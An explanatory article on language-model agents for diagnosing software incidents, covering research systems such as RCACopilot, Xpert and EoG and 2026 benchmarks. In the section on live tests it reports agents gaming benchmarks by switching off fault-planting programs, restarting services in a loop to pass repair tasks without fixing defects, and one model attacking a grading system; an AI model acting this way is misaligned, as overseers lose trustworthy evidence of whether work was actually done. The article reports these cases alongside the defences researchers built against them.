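# Language models in software incident diagnosis and the engineers who oversee them

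## What happens during a software incident, and what can a language model do in it?

A software incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running software service that needs a response, such as when a shop stops taking payments or a mail system holds messages for hours. Companies that run such services have an on-call engineer for each shift, including nights and weekends, who answers alerts and leads the first response. Since about 2023, researchers and software companies have tried giving parts of that work to language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. A model can now read the alerts, look up further data, propose a cause and, in some setups, carry out the repair. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from test systems or from companies describing their own products.

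### From the alert to a suspect

In an invented example, an online shop deploys (puts into live use) a new version of its checkout service at 21:40. This service takes orders and charges customers' cards. At 21:52 the share of failed checkouts passes 5%, and a monitoring rule sends the on-call engineer's phone an alert, an automatic message that a measurement has crossed a limit. She gets six more alerts within five minutes because the mobile app and the order emails also depend on checkout.

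Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, split the life of an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Detection happens when the alerts fire. Triage means judging how bad the problem is and who should deal with it. Here, the engineer confirms that real orders are failing, treats the seven alerts as one problem and declares an incident. According to *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the discipline of keeping services running), whoever declares an incident at Google usually becomes its commander. The commander coordinates the response and can hand the technical work to an operations lead and the public updates to a communications lead. In a small shop at ten at night, one person fills all three roles.

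A diagnosis is a claim about which component caused the incident and what went wrong in it. It relies on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself, which comes mainly in three forms. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as the error rate or the response time. In this incident, they show errors climbing from 21:45. Logs are time-stamped text records of single events. The checkout service's logs hold thousands of lines about requests that timed out while waiting for a database connection. A trace records one customer's request as it moves from service to service, with the time it spent in each. The traces of failed orders end inside checkout, before any contact with the card processor, which rules it out as the cause.

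The engineer may also have a runbook, written instructions for handling a known kind of alert or failure. Runbooks help because incidents repeat. Chen and colleagues studied a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service and found that about 94% of the recurring ones came back within 20 days. But runbooks can be vague or out of date. In the Microsoft guide they reproduce, the engineer is directed to a dashboard, then a table of errors, then "the logs", with no explanation of what to look for there. The guide's writers added the table only some time after it appeared.

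The shop also deployed a new version at 21:40. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another handbook chapter, recommends looking early at whatever changed last, since a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a test for incident agents using figures from a large cloud service, where bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents. This gives the advice some support, though most of those incidents had other causes, such as failed dependencies and infrastructure. During one outage at Google, an engineer compared the time of that day's release with the time of the alerts and ruled the release out. In the shop the times fit, so the new version is a possible cause, but the timing alone doesn't confirm it.

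### Why the repair often comes first

At 21:58 the engineer still does not know what is wrong with the new version, but she rolls it back, reinstalling the previous one. By 22:06 checkouts succeed again. The rollback is a form of mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not anyone knows the cause.

For a major outage, Google's handbook reverses the order of the four-stage scheme and teaches engineers to mitigate before they diagnose. It advises them to ignore the instinct to look for the cause first, and compares them to novice pilots, who learn to fly the aeroplane before troubleshooting. Google calls actions such as rolling back a deployment or steering traffic away from a failing region "generic mitigations". They can disrupt other things, but they are quick and require much less knowledge than a patch. An engineer only needs to believe that the deployment probably has something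 to do with the errors and that the old version still works to roll back, whereas she would have to know what the new code does wrong to write a correct patch.

Without a generic mitigation ready, an incident can take a lot of time and people to resolve. One failure that kept customers in Europe from creating new computing clusters on Google's cloud lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, and 41 people joined the incident chat. Google lists the lack of a ready generic mitigation among the gaps the outage exposed.

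Mitigating without a diagnosis also has drawbacks, as Google's account of a 2017 failure of its Home speakers shows. A new software version fetched voice-recognition files about 50 times more often than expected. A developer noticed the extra traffic and stopped the release. The team then blamed a known bug, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. When users began to see errors, the team raised the limit again and the errors stopped. The release reached every device on a Saturday, and users lost half of their requests over that weekend until the team raised the limit a third time. Each mitigation worked, but it also removed the pressure to find the cause. Google's reviewers concluded that the team should have held the release after the first mitigation until it knew the cause.

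### The trouble with "root cause"

The next morning, the shop's engineers finish the diagnosis. Checkout normally uses about 20 database connections at once in the evening. The new version opens two connections per order instead of one, because it also checks discount codes. A promotional email at 21:30 had doubled the number of orders, so checkout needed about 80 connections. Two years earlier, someone had capped the service at 50. All three conditions were necessary for the incident. The new version or the promotion alone would have required only about 40 connections, and a cap of 100 would have been enough for both.

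Richard Cook, a physician who wrote about hazardous systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that it is a mistake to ask which fault is the root cause. Such systems have layers of defence, so an overt failure takes several faults together, none of them sufficient alone. He says that singling out one as "the" cause meets a social need for something to blame. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a web-operations engineer's commentary on Cook, applies the argument to large websites and predicts that colleagues will find his rejection of a single root cause controversial. Google's handbook takes a middle position. It uses the term "root cause" throughout, but concedes that engineers can often find only probable factors, which may be causes only in combination.

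An incomplete diagnosis can be good enough to act on. "The new checkout version exhausts the database connections" leaves out the promotion and the cap, but it names a component and a fault, so the developers know what to fix before they deploy again. It is harder to mark such a diagnosis right or wrong. Tian and colleagues plant each fault in their test in a single service so that there is an unambiguous right answer. A good mark on such a test is evidence that a model can find a planted fault, but it is weaker evidence that the model can diagnose an incident like the shop's, which required three conditions at once.

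The last step is a written review, called a postmortem, that explains what happened, how the responders found it, and what would prevent a repeat. Google's *Incident Management Guide* recommends an honest and prompt document, shared widely, with agreed deadlines for the corrective work. The review of the European cluster outage contained 28 corrective items. Cook warns those who write or read postmortems that once people know the outcome, the signs that pointed to it look far more obvious than they did at the time. A language model can quickly draft a review from the chat record, but not everyone welcomes this. Hochstein's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* responds to a joke advertisement for a tool that writes incident reports for other AI systems to read.

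### Models, agents and access

A language model is a program that has learned to continue a piece of text by training on a very large amount of text. Given the shop's alert and fifty log lines, it can summarise them or suggest what might explain them. On its own, it has no connection to the shop and can use only what someone pastes in.

A language model connects to outside systems through tool calls. A tool call is one request by the model to such a system, such as a log query or a restart command. The model writes the request as text in an agreed format, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. An agent is a language model that chooses and issues tool calls in a loop, reading each result before the next step. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), the developer of one such product also emphasizes that the model is "deciding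 its own trajectory". This distinguishes an agent from an automated runbook, which follows the steps its author wrote down. In the checkout incident, an agent might request error rates by service, see that checkout stands out, fetch the checkout logs, find the database timeouts, and only then request the list of recent deployments, whereas different logs would have led it to a different next step.

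An agent's permissions determine what it can do to the shop. Read-only access lets it inspect a system but not change it, which requires write access. Tian and colleagues' test system has 19 tools, covering both kinds of access. The read-only tools return alerts, metrics, logs, traces, a map of the services and their source code. Others restart a service, add capacity, roll back a version, change a configuration or deploy a patch. A layer of rules checks the target of each request to make such a change and blocks forbidden operations.

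The division between observing a system and changing it affects diagnosis as well as repair. Google describes troubleshooting as a cycle of forming hypotheses and testing them. An engineer can test a hypothesis by comparing it with what the system already shows, or by "treating" the system, which means changing something in a controlled way and watching the result. An agent with read-only access can use only the first method, so it will sometimes have to stop at a probable cause where a person with full permissions could test further. Observing and changing are also not always easy to separate. Turning on more detailed logging helps an engineer observe the system but also changes it, and Google's handbook warns that this can make a slow service slower and the evidence harder to interpret.

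### Dividing the work

Engineers studied how people share control with machines long before language models, mostly in aviation and industrial plants. In one arrangement, which they call supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors an automated system and can intervene or take over. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, an unsigned reference page, reports that Thomas Sheridan compares the supervisor to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The shop's engineers plan and teach before the incident, when they decide what the agent may touch and write its instructions. They monitor and intervene during the incident, at ten at night, and learn from it in the review.

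*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. Older scales ranked automation on a single line from manual to automatic, as if more automation always meant less human control.

| Stage | What an assistant could do in the checkout incident | Access |
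|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collect error rates, checkout logs, a few traces and the list of recent deployments | Read-only |
| Analysing it | Group the seven alerts into one incident; propose that the new version exhausts the database connections | Read-only |
| Choosing an action | Recommend a rollback rather than a restart, after which the errors would soon return | Read-only |
| Carrying it out | Reinstall the previous version and check that the errors fall | Write |

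An assistant can do more or less within each stage. At the third, it might list every option, recommend one, or announce that it will proceed unless someone objects. Many companies will want an approval gate before the fourth stage, so that the agent must wait for a person to permit the action.

Agents fit the scheme imperfectly because their first two stages, gathering data and analysing it, overlap. An agent chooses which log to fetch next based on what it already suspects, so an engineer who delegates only the gathering of data also delegates some of the judgement about what to leave out. She still decides whether to roll back, but she relies on data the agent selected, and people tend to accept automated suggestions without enough checking (automation bias). Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes what people do rather than just reducing their work.

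### Use in late 2026

Vendors now sell assistants for all four stages, and most descriptions of them come from the vendors. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, put its DevOps Agent on general sale in March, describing it as a "teammate" that resolves and prevents incidents. AWS also says that an alert from the paging service PagerDuty can start an investigation automatically. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS bills for the agent's time by the second, and that many developers on Reddit questioned the lack of an accountability model. A successor, Ops Agent, followed in December. The same month, the telemetry company Honeycomb (2026) released agents that it says link every finding to its source. NeuBird offered an agent to act as incident commander. It brings in people when human judgement is needed, according to an executive quoted in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens,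 2026), which was published by a paid media partner of the AWS conference.

It is harder to establish how many companies rely on such tools. Traversal, which sells one, claims in *The State of AI in Incident Response in 2026* (2026) that nearly every large company's reliability team runs some form of AI, though mostly to correlate signals faster and not to isolate causes. Traversal's *AI for SRE* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 85% of enterprises will use AI tools for site reliability by 2029, up from under 5% in 2025. Either adoption rose sharply within a year or "some form of AI" includes much more than Gartner counted. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports how one customer, Delta Air Lines, controls its AI agents in general. According to the airline's chief architect, the agents work under human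 supervision, and a switch can block traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold.

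## How does a model get from an alert to a proposed cause?

Designs for this task differ mainly in how the model gets its evidence. In the earliest, from 2023, the model read the incident ticket and guessed the cause. Later systems gave it data collected by a fixed procedure or let it choose its own queries. In January 2026, IBM researchers proposed an agent that investigates under tighter control. Microsoft researchers developed the 2023 and 2024 designs. Newer models have since replaced the ones those designs used, so their scores are out of date, but each design had a weakness that later ones tried to fix.

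### Guessing from the ticket

An engineer or a monitoring program reports an incident by opening a ticket with a title and a short summary of the symptoms. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could work out the cause from those two fields alone. In one of their examples, a customer tries to attach a virtual machine to an online workspace and the connection times out. It fails because the product does not let customers attach a private machine directly to a public workspace. The ticket does not mention this rule, so a model needs some knowledge of the product to identify the cause.

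Ahmed and colleagues supplied that knowledge by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on specialised examples. Their data covered 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They trained four of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on older tickets and the causes engineers had recorded for them, then tested the models on newer tickets. They used only each ticket's original summary, because engineers often add the answer later.

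The results were difficult to score. The usual automatic measures compare the model's wording with the recorded cause, and by those measures RoBERTa, a much smaller model, did about as well as most of the GPT models. But RoBERTa produced only 160 different answers for 2,621 incidents. An answer such as "There is a bug in the code" shares words with many recorded causes, so it can score well without helping engineers diagnose the incident.

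The researchers therefore contacted the owners of 50 recent incidents, the people who had handled them, and 25 replied. For each GPT model, an owner picked the best of five suggested causes and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. The average rating ranged from 2.40 to 2.88 across the GPT models, compared with 1.56 for RoBERTa. More than 70% of the owners rated the models three or higher for overall usefulness.

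These ratings somewhat overstate how useful the models would be to an on-call engineer, who would have five candidates and no easy way to choose between them. The owners already knew the cause when they picked the best suggestion. One owner was impressed that a model's suggestion matched a cause that engineers found only during the postmortem. Another worried that a wrong suggestion would make the investigation longer. A third pointed out that the incident database lacks much of the information a model would need.

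### Borrowing causes from past incidents

Fine-tuning is expensive, and a company has to repeat it as its services change. A fine-tuned model also cannot reliably recall the details of the incidents in its training data. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) left the model unchanged and instead put relevant past incidents into its prompt, the text it receives before it answers.

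The dataset contained 101,308 incidents, nearly all of which served as a library of past cases. A model smaller than GPT-4 summarized each incident, in one example reducing 864 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 89. Another program turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new ticket arrives, the system computes its embedding and finds the 20 past incidents closest to it. It puts their titles, summaries and causes into the prompt, adds the new ticket, and ends with the words "Root Cause:" for GPT-4 to continue.

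Incident owners rated the results on 28 incidents. GPT-4 given past incidents averaged 2.47 out of 5 for correctness, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 averaged 1.72. The 2.47 isn't directly comparable to the 2.88 in the earlier study, where owners picked the best of five suggestions and the incidents were different. Part of the improvement over GPT-3 came from GPT-4 being a stronger model, since an older GPT-3.5 model given past incidents in the same way averaged only 1.69.

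On the automatic measures, including 20 past incidents similar to the new one in the prompt improved GPT-4's scores by about 50% over a prompt with none, while 20 random incidents improved them by about 6%. So the model benefits mostly from the content of the similar cases, and less from examples of what an answer should look like. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a ticket about a blocked cable repair closely matched an earlier one. GPT-4 repeated the earlier cause almost word for word, and that cause was correct. Adding more incidents did not always help, as a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer text scored about 10% worse with its prompt filled with roughly 160 incidents than with 20.

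This works when incidents recur, but 10.7% of the incidents had nothing similar in the library. The system also ignores the age of past cases, so it can propose an outdated cause. It still reads only the ticket, so it has no evidence to distinguish incidents with the same symptoms but different causes.

### Collecting the evidence by a fixed procedure

At about the same time, Chen and colleagues built RCACopilot, which collects telemetry before the model makes any judgement. It does this with handlers, small automated procedures that engineers write, each for one type of alert. A handler works like a decision tree. Some steps run a query, and the result determines which branch comes next. Others widen or narrow the search, for example from a whole group of servers to a single machine, or recommend a repair such as a restart. The handler for messages stuck in a delivery queue first checks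 whether the problem is a known one. If it isn't, the handler examines the program's threads to find out whether they are blocking one another.

An incident at Microsoft's email service shows why this helps. The alert showed only that a mail server could not connect to another server. The error log showed an unknown host, which suggests a problem with looking up addresses. But the handler also counted the machine's open network sockets, and a single process held 14,923 of the 15,276. The machine had run out of ports, the numbered channels it uses for network traffic.

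The model then does two jobs. First it condenses the handler's output into 120 to 140 words. Next it receives that summary with five past incidents, each from a different category of cause, and has to pick the one that most likely shares a cause with the new incident or choose "Unseen incident". It also explains its choice. RCACopilot selects the five by a formula that favours recent cases:

similarity = 1 / (1 + distance) × e^(−0.3 × time between the incidents)

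Distance here means the distance between the two incidents' embeddings. If the formula counts time in days, a ten-day-old incident gets about 5% of the weight of an equally similar one from today. This weighting suits a service where most incidents that recur do so within 20 days.

Chen and colleagues tested RCACopilot on a quarter of 653 incidents and used the rest as the library it could draw on. Each incident had one label, so its micro-F1 of 0.766 means that it labeled 76.6% of the test incidents correctly. Its macro-F1, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, was only 0.533, so it did worse on rare causes. That is a serious weakness because about a quarter of the year's incidents fell into cause categories that engineers had not seen before. The model can invent a label for such an incident. It labeled one "I/O Bottleneck", and engineers later concluded that the cause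 was a full disk.

Both the summary and the past incidents contributed to the score. Micro-F1 fell to 0.689 when the researchers replaced the summary with the handler's raw output, and to 0.525 when they also added the alert text. GPT-4 scored 0.026 with the summary but no past incidents, probably because it could not predict Microsoft's category names.

RCACopilot depends on engineers having foreseen the problem. It cannot help if nobody has written a handler for the alert or if the monitoring misses the incident. Handlers also take work to write and maintain, and one Microsoft team had 213 of them in use. RCACopilot's answer is also only a category. "CodeRegression" means that new code contains a bug, but the engineer still has to find it.

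### Suggesting the next query

Handlers have trouble keeping up with engineers' questions, which change quickly. Microsoft's engineers search telemetry by writing queries in KQL, the company's own query language. *XPERT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 712,222 of these queries from 346,508 incident tickets. In an average month, more than 60% of a service's queries followed patterns that had not appeared in earlier months. But most queries were short, and over half of the incidents had only one query on record, so a tool that could draft the first query would cover much of the recorded searching.

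Xpert does this by much the same method as the GPT-4 study. It takes the ticket and the first few comments, finds similar past incidents from the same service, and gives GPT-4 the queries that engineers wrote for them. GPT-4 writes a query for the new incident and a template that leaves the specific values blank. A separate program checks the query's grammar and, if simple cleaning does not fix an error, sends the query back to the model with the error message. The engineer can then run the draft, change it or ignore it. The query she ends up using goes into the library, so the system can adapt without retraining.

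In 3,000 tests on past incidents, the model's full query was identical to the engineer's 29.18% of the time. In a one-month trial on a live Microsoft service, the two were identical 17.69% of the time. An exact match is a strict standard, since a differently worded query can return the same data. A match also doesn't show that the query helped find the cause, because the engineer's first query may not have led her to it. The trial measured how closely the queries matched and how quickly they arrived (in about five seconds), but not whether incidents ended sooner.

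Jiang and colleagues describe a failure that is likely to recur with any such tool. The engineer's query was short, but it contained a time and an activity identifier that appeared nowhere in the ticket. Xpert instead wrote a query similar to ones engineers had often used for that service. Such a query can run without error and return real data that has little to do with the incident. With Xpert, an engineer at least reads the result before anyone writes the next query.

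### Letting the model choose its own queries

*Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) applied a general pattern for agents called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". The model first writes a "thought", a sentence or two about what information is needed. It then writes an "action", which names a tool and the query to send it. The result comes back as an "observation", and the model writes its next thought. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches the limit of 20 rounds.

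RCACopilot's handlers can branch only in ways that the engineers who wrote them planned, whereas a ReAct agent can follow up an error message that nobody anticipated, if it has a suitable tool. But the agent can also stop too soon. In the sample run that Roy and colleagues print, the agent makes one tool call to get the details of an incident, which show that a test has failed. It then gives the likely cause as a failed task in that test, which is little more than a restatement of the symptom.

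Such an agent is hard to test realistically because it may ask for data that the engineers never looked at, and engineers don't record every step they take. A realistic test system must be able to answer many plausible questions, including unhelpful ones. Roy and colleagues knew of no such system at the time, so in their main experiment the agent had no live telemetry and could only consult the incident report and search past incidents. They regard the result as a lower bound on what an agent could do with better tools.

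Even so, the agent performed about as well as strong methods without a loop and made far fewer factual errors. Adding engineers' discussions of past incidents brought no significant improvement, which surprised the researchers. They had also tried to write sample investigations for the prompt, but found it extremely difficult to reason from a ticket's title and description to the true cause. This suggests that many tickets don't contain enough information, and that a model that names the right cause from a ticket is often matching the ticket to a familiar case. In a separate case study, Roy and colleagues worked with a Microsoft team to connect the agent to the diagnostic services the team used in its investigations.

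### Guiding the agent with a map

By 2026, realistic test systems existed, and ReAct agents did badly on at least one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best ReAct agent found about one in seven of the true causes (13.81% recall) in a single attempt on ITBench, an open-source benchmark for agents that diagnose and resolve IT problems.

They trace much of this to the order in which agents examine evidence. In one experiment they rearranged the steps of investigations to lead from the symptoms to the cause, without adding any information. The share of incidents that the agent diagnosed correctly in most runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. An agent that formed a wrong idea early tended to keep it even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. Agents also abandoned their plans, repeated tool calls and made syntax errors, all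 of which used up the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once.

Their alternative, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), starts from a map of the system. The points on the map are services, configurations and other components, and the lines show which depends on which. A conventional program, the controller, decides where to go on the map, and the model judges one component at a time. An investigation proceeds as follows:

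1. The controller makes a list of components to examine, beginning with those that raised alerts.
2. It takes one component from the list and fetches its logs, metrics and traces for the period of the incident, a list of its neighbours, and any messages about them.
3. The model reads this material and labels the component. "Origin" means that a specific change there, such as a deployment, explains the incident. "Symptom" means that the component is suffering from a problem elsewhere. The other labels are "healthy" and "defer", for evidence that does not settle the matter.
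4. The model also names other components that could explain the trouble, and the controller adds them to the list.
5. If the component's label has changed, the controller sends the new label to its neighbours and puts them back on the list.

The loop ends when the list is empty or the controller reaches a fixed step limit. The controller then selects each origin that has no other origin upstream of it, and the model writes the report.

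Jha and colleagues call the fifth step semantic belief propagation. They borrow the idea from Judea Pearl's belief propagation, in which connected points in a network update their probabilities by exchanging messages. EoG's messages contain labels and summaries of evidence instead of probabilities. To prevent endless revision, the controller sets a component to "defer" if its label changes too many times.

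The worked example has four services in a chain: a front end, a gateway, a processor and a database. During a flash sale, extra traffic grows at each stage, partly because failed requests are sent again, until the database runs out of memory. The alert comes from the gateway. The service map has no line from the gateway to the processor, but the traces show the failed calls, so the model adds it. The investigation then reaches the database, where the memory error looks like an obvious cause. If it stopped there, engineers would restart the database while the excess traffic kept coming. Messages from the neighbouring services lead the model to re-examine the database and correct its label.

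Jha and colleagues give control to a conventional program because such a program does not lose its plan or write faulty tool calls. The program also keeps a permanent record of every label, so an engineer can review the investigation. The model can only request data and cannot run its own code. Its labels are still judgements, however, and the program will pass a wrong label to the neighbours just as it would a correct one.

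On ITBench, EoG improved on the F1 score of ReAct agents by a factor of seven on average. F1 combines how many true causes an agent finds with how many of its claims are true, and here it gave credit for what an agent got right in most of its runs. The 13.81% is a different measure, so the gain does not mean that recall rose to 97%. The paper also reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working as a ReAct agent, was right in most runs on 74% of the scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with 13.81% for the best agent unless the scoring or the set-up was different. A model that is already right on 74% of scenarios also has little room for a sevenfold gain, so larger gains by weaker models probably raised the average. Jha is also the lead author of ITBench, so a test by an outside group would be more convincing.

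### The checkout incident in three designs

The online shop failed because the new version used a second database connection per order, the promotional email went out, and the old cap on connections was still in place. No one has tested these systems on this failure, but their designs suggest where each could go wrong.

In a system like RCACopilot, the alert about failed checkouts starts a handler. Suppose the handler's author had mostly seen the card processor fail, so the handler checks the processor and collects checkout's logs but doesn't fetch the list of deployments. The logs are full of timeouts from requests waiting for a database connection. If an overloaded database caused the same timeouts last week, that incident will rank high because it is both similar and recent, and the model may choose "database overload" when the right answer is "Unseen incident". Even if someone later added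 deployments to the handler, the system would at best report a code regression, without mentioning the second connection.

A ReAct agent can request the deployments even if no one planned that step. After reading the logs, it might look for recent changes and find the release at 21:40. It might equally look at traffic first and find that orders doubled after 21:30. That increase seems to explain the timeouts, so the agent could name the promotion as the cause and never check the deployments. Another run on the same data could blame the release. The agent could also stop after reading the logs and report that checkout cannot get database connections, which the engineer could have read there herself.

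EoG would begin with the components that raised alerts, including checkout, the mobile app and the order emails. The model would probably label the app and the emails as symptoms of checkout, and at first it would label checkout as a symptom of the database. It would find no fault in the database. The controller would then send the "healthy" label back to checkout, and the model would examine checkout again. If engineers have included deployments in the data request, the model would have good reason to label the new version as the origin. If they haven't, it may have to choose "defer".

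The other two conditions are harder for EoG to find. The shop's marketing system never calls checkout. Customers connect the two when they click on the offer, so a map of software dependencies has no line between them. The cap could appear on the map as a configuration, but the "origin" label requires a change that explains the incident, and nobody has changed the cap for two years. So EoG would probably report only the new version. The engineer could roll back based on that report, but she would not learn about the cap.

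## How often is the proposed cause right?

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on failures planted in a live system, and the agents named the right cause in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs. In two other benchmarks from 2026, the best scores for finding the cause are below 50%. None of these figures comes from a real outage. Each depends on what the researchers accept as a right answer and on what evidence the agent can see.

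### What counts as a right answer

A diagnosis names a component and what went wrong in it, and a test can check either part or both. In the shop's incident, "checkout" is the right component, but an engineer learns little from that alone because the alerts already pointed there. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) checks whether the model identifies the components that caused the incident. Chen and colleagues marked RCACopilot only on the category of cause. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues require both parts, so an agent gets credit for locating a fault only if it names exactly the right service and the right artifact, such as the responsible code or configuration.

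Exact matching is cheap and repeatable, but Clark and colleagues found that it often marks correct diagnoses as wrong because the permitted labels overlap. A wrong password, for example, could be a configuration fault or an authentication fault. They use a language model as the judge instead. It compares the agent's written diagnosis with a description of the planted fault and answers nine yes-or-no questions, three on each of these topics:

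- Where the fault began, as opposed to which components merely suffered from it.
- What the fault was, including concrete details such as the wrong port number.
- How far it reached: whether the diagnosis covers every component involved, leaves out the uninvolved ones and describes the symptoms correctly.

The topics have equal weight, so the score is the number of yes answers divided by nine, and a diagnosis needs seven to pass. An agent that gets a whole topic wrong fails, but an incomplete diagnosis can still pass. Suppose an agent diagnosed the shop's incident as "the new checkout version exhausts the database connections". It would probably lose one point for not mentioning the second connection per order and another for leaving out the promotion and the cap. It would then pass with seven points, despite omitting two of the three conditions.

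To check the judge, an expert independently marked 100 diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Clark and colleagues chose as judge, agreed with the expert on 95, while GPT-5.4 agreed on 85. Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the four agents in the test, which could raise their scores.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) grade only the repair, not the diagnosis, because they found text-matching checks too brittle and considered rubric grading too subjective.

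### Tests on recorded evidence

The easiest way to compare models is to record the telemetry of a failure once and give every model the same files. The models then can't test a hypothesis by changing the system or fetch data that nobody saved. Clark and colleagues argue that this reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs.

ITBench-AA is a test of this kind. Fu and colleagues, who compared a dozen benchmarks, list it as 59 tasks on recorded evidence, although its launch post describes the task as diagnosing "live systems". When it launched in May 2026, every leading model scored below 50%. The news aggregator tokenfeed gives 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, 46% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini scored lower than GPT-5.5 despite taking an average of 83 turns per task, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the best score has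 probably risen.

Comparing these scores with other results from the same family of tests is risky. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the original reliability scenarios, but those agents worked on live systems and their tasks included repairs. Differences in scoring and set-up probably also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 30% here, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash reached 74% in the IBM paper on EoG.

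ORCA-bench, another recorded test, has 884 incident tasks and 195 controls without a fault. Fu and colleagues found that the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. The controls matter because on-call engineers get false alarms, and a model that always names a cause would send them looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Most of the other benchmarks can't measure this, since every task in them contains a fault.

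### Tests on live systems

In a live test, researchers run a real application with simulated customers, plant a fault and let the agent investigate. The agent can request any data the system produces and see how the system responds to a repair. Live tests cost more, and two runs of the same task can go differently.

Agents can also exploit flaws in the test. Clark and colleagues point out that in two older live benchmarks, including the original ITBench, an agent could find the programs that cause the faults and switch them off. Restarting everything in a loop was enough to pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading system after the researchers forgot to include the submission criteria. SREGym now hides its fault-planting software from the agent, and Fu and colleagues have other agents try to cheat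 on each task before accepting it.

The four main benchmarks of 2026 differ so much in what they count as success that their best scores don't form a ranking:

| Source | Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 90 failures on live systems | At least seven of nine points for the diagnosis | 72.6% (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | 59 tasks on recorded evidence | Naming the responsible components | 47% at launch (Claude Opus 4.7) |
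| Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults per run on live systems | Naming the exact service and artifact | 49.1% (Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5) |
| Fu and colleagues | 20 repair tasks on live systems | A safe repair that lasts | 59% across all effort settings (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Which failures agents can diagnose

SREGym's applications run on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, restarts and connects the parts of an application across many machines. Of SREGym's 90 failures, 34 come from older benchmarks and 43 resemble them. The other 13 are new kinds, such as hardware failures and failures with several interacting causes.

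Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Stratus. The first two are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stratus is a research agent for incidents, and several of the same researchers helped build it. Each pairing of agent and model attempted every failure three times, both with and without unrelated disturbances, which the researchers call noise.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, quiet | Right diagnosis, noise | Successful repair, quiet | Successful repair, noise |
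|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

The best pairing got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 60.7% of its runs. The agents' average times to a diagnosis ranged from about 2 to 11 minutes.

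The agents were much less accurate on unfamiliar failures than on familiar ones, which the averages don't show. In the quiet system, Claude Code diagnosed 74.5% of the failures from older benchmarks and 38.5% of the new kinds. For Codex, the figures were 76.5% and 25.6%.

One of the new failures is a faulty disk that returns occasional read errors, which crash the databases on that machine. In the quiet system, none of the three agents scored more than two points out of nine in any run. The agents attributed the errors to dropped connections, heavy traffic or an application that handled errors badly. They never suggested checking the disk, which is a standard step for a reliability engineer.

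Another group of new failures resembles the shop's incident. A faulty setting makes an application generate too much work, for example by repeating every failed request up to 30 times. A separate limit on processing power or memory leaves the system too little capacity to handle that work. The system then stays overloaded even after the triggering event has passed. Agents usually found the faulty setting because it showed up in traces, but they almost never found the limit, which produces no errors of its own. In one run Codex did find a limit, but it dismissed the faulty setting as a side effect. No agent identified how the two interacted. The cap on the shop's database connections is a limit of this kind, and an agent would have to look for it deliberately.

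### Noise and the first plausible anomaly

When an engineer investigates an incident, something else in the system is usually wrong too. To imitate this, Clark and colleagues added small disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a service that crashes and restarts, lost network traffic, or another program using up a machine's capacity. Every five minutes their software picked two at random and ran each for two minutes. The agent saw the disturbances' symptoms mixed with those of the planted failure.

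Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every pairing, by 10 to 11 percentage points for three of them and by 2 points for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, which already had the lowest rate. The researchers read through the agents' steps and found that all of the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure. Sometimes that anomaly was noise. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the noise the agent was investigating.

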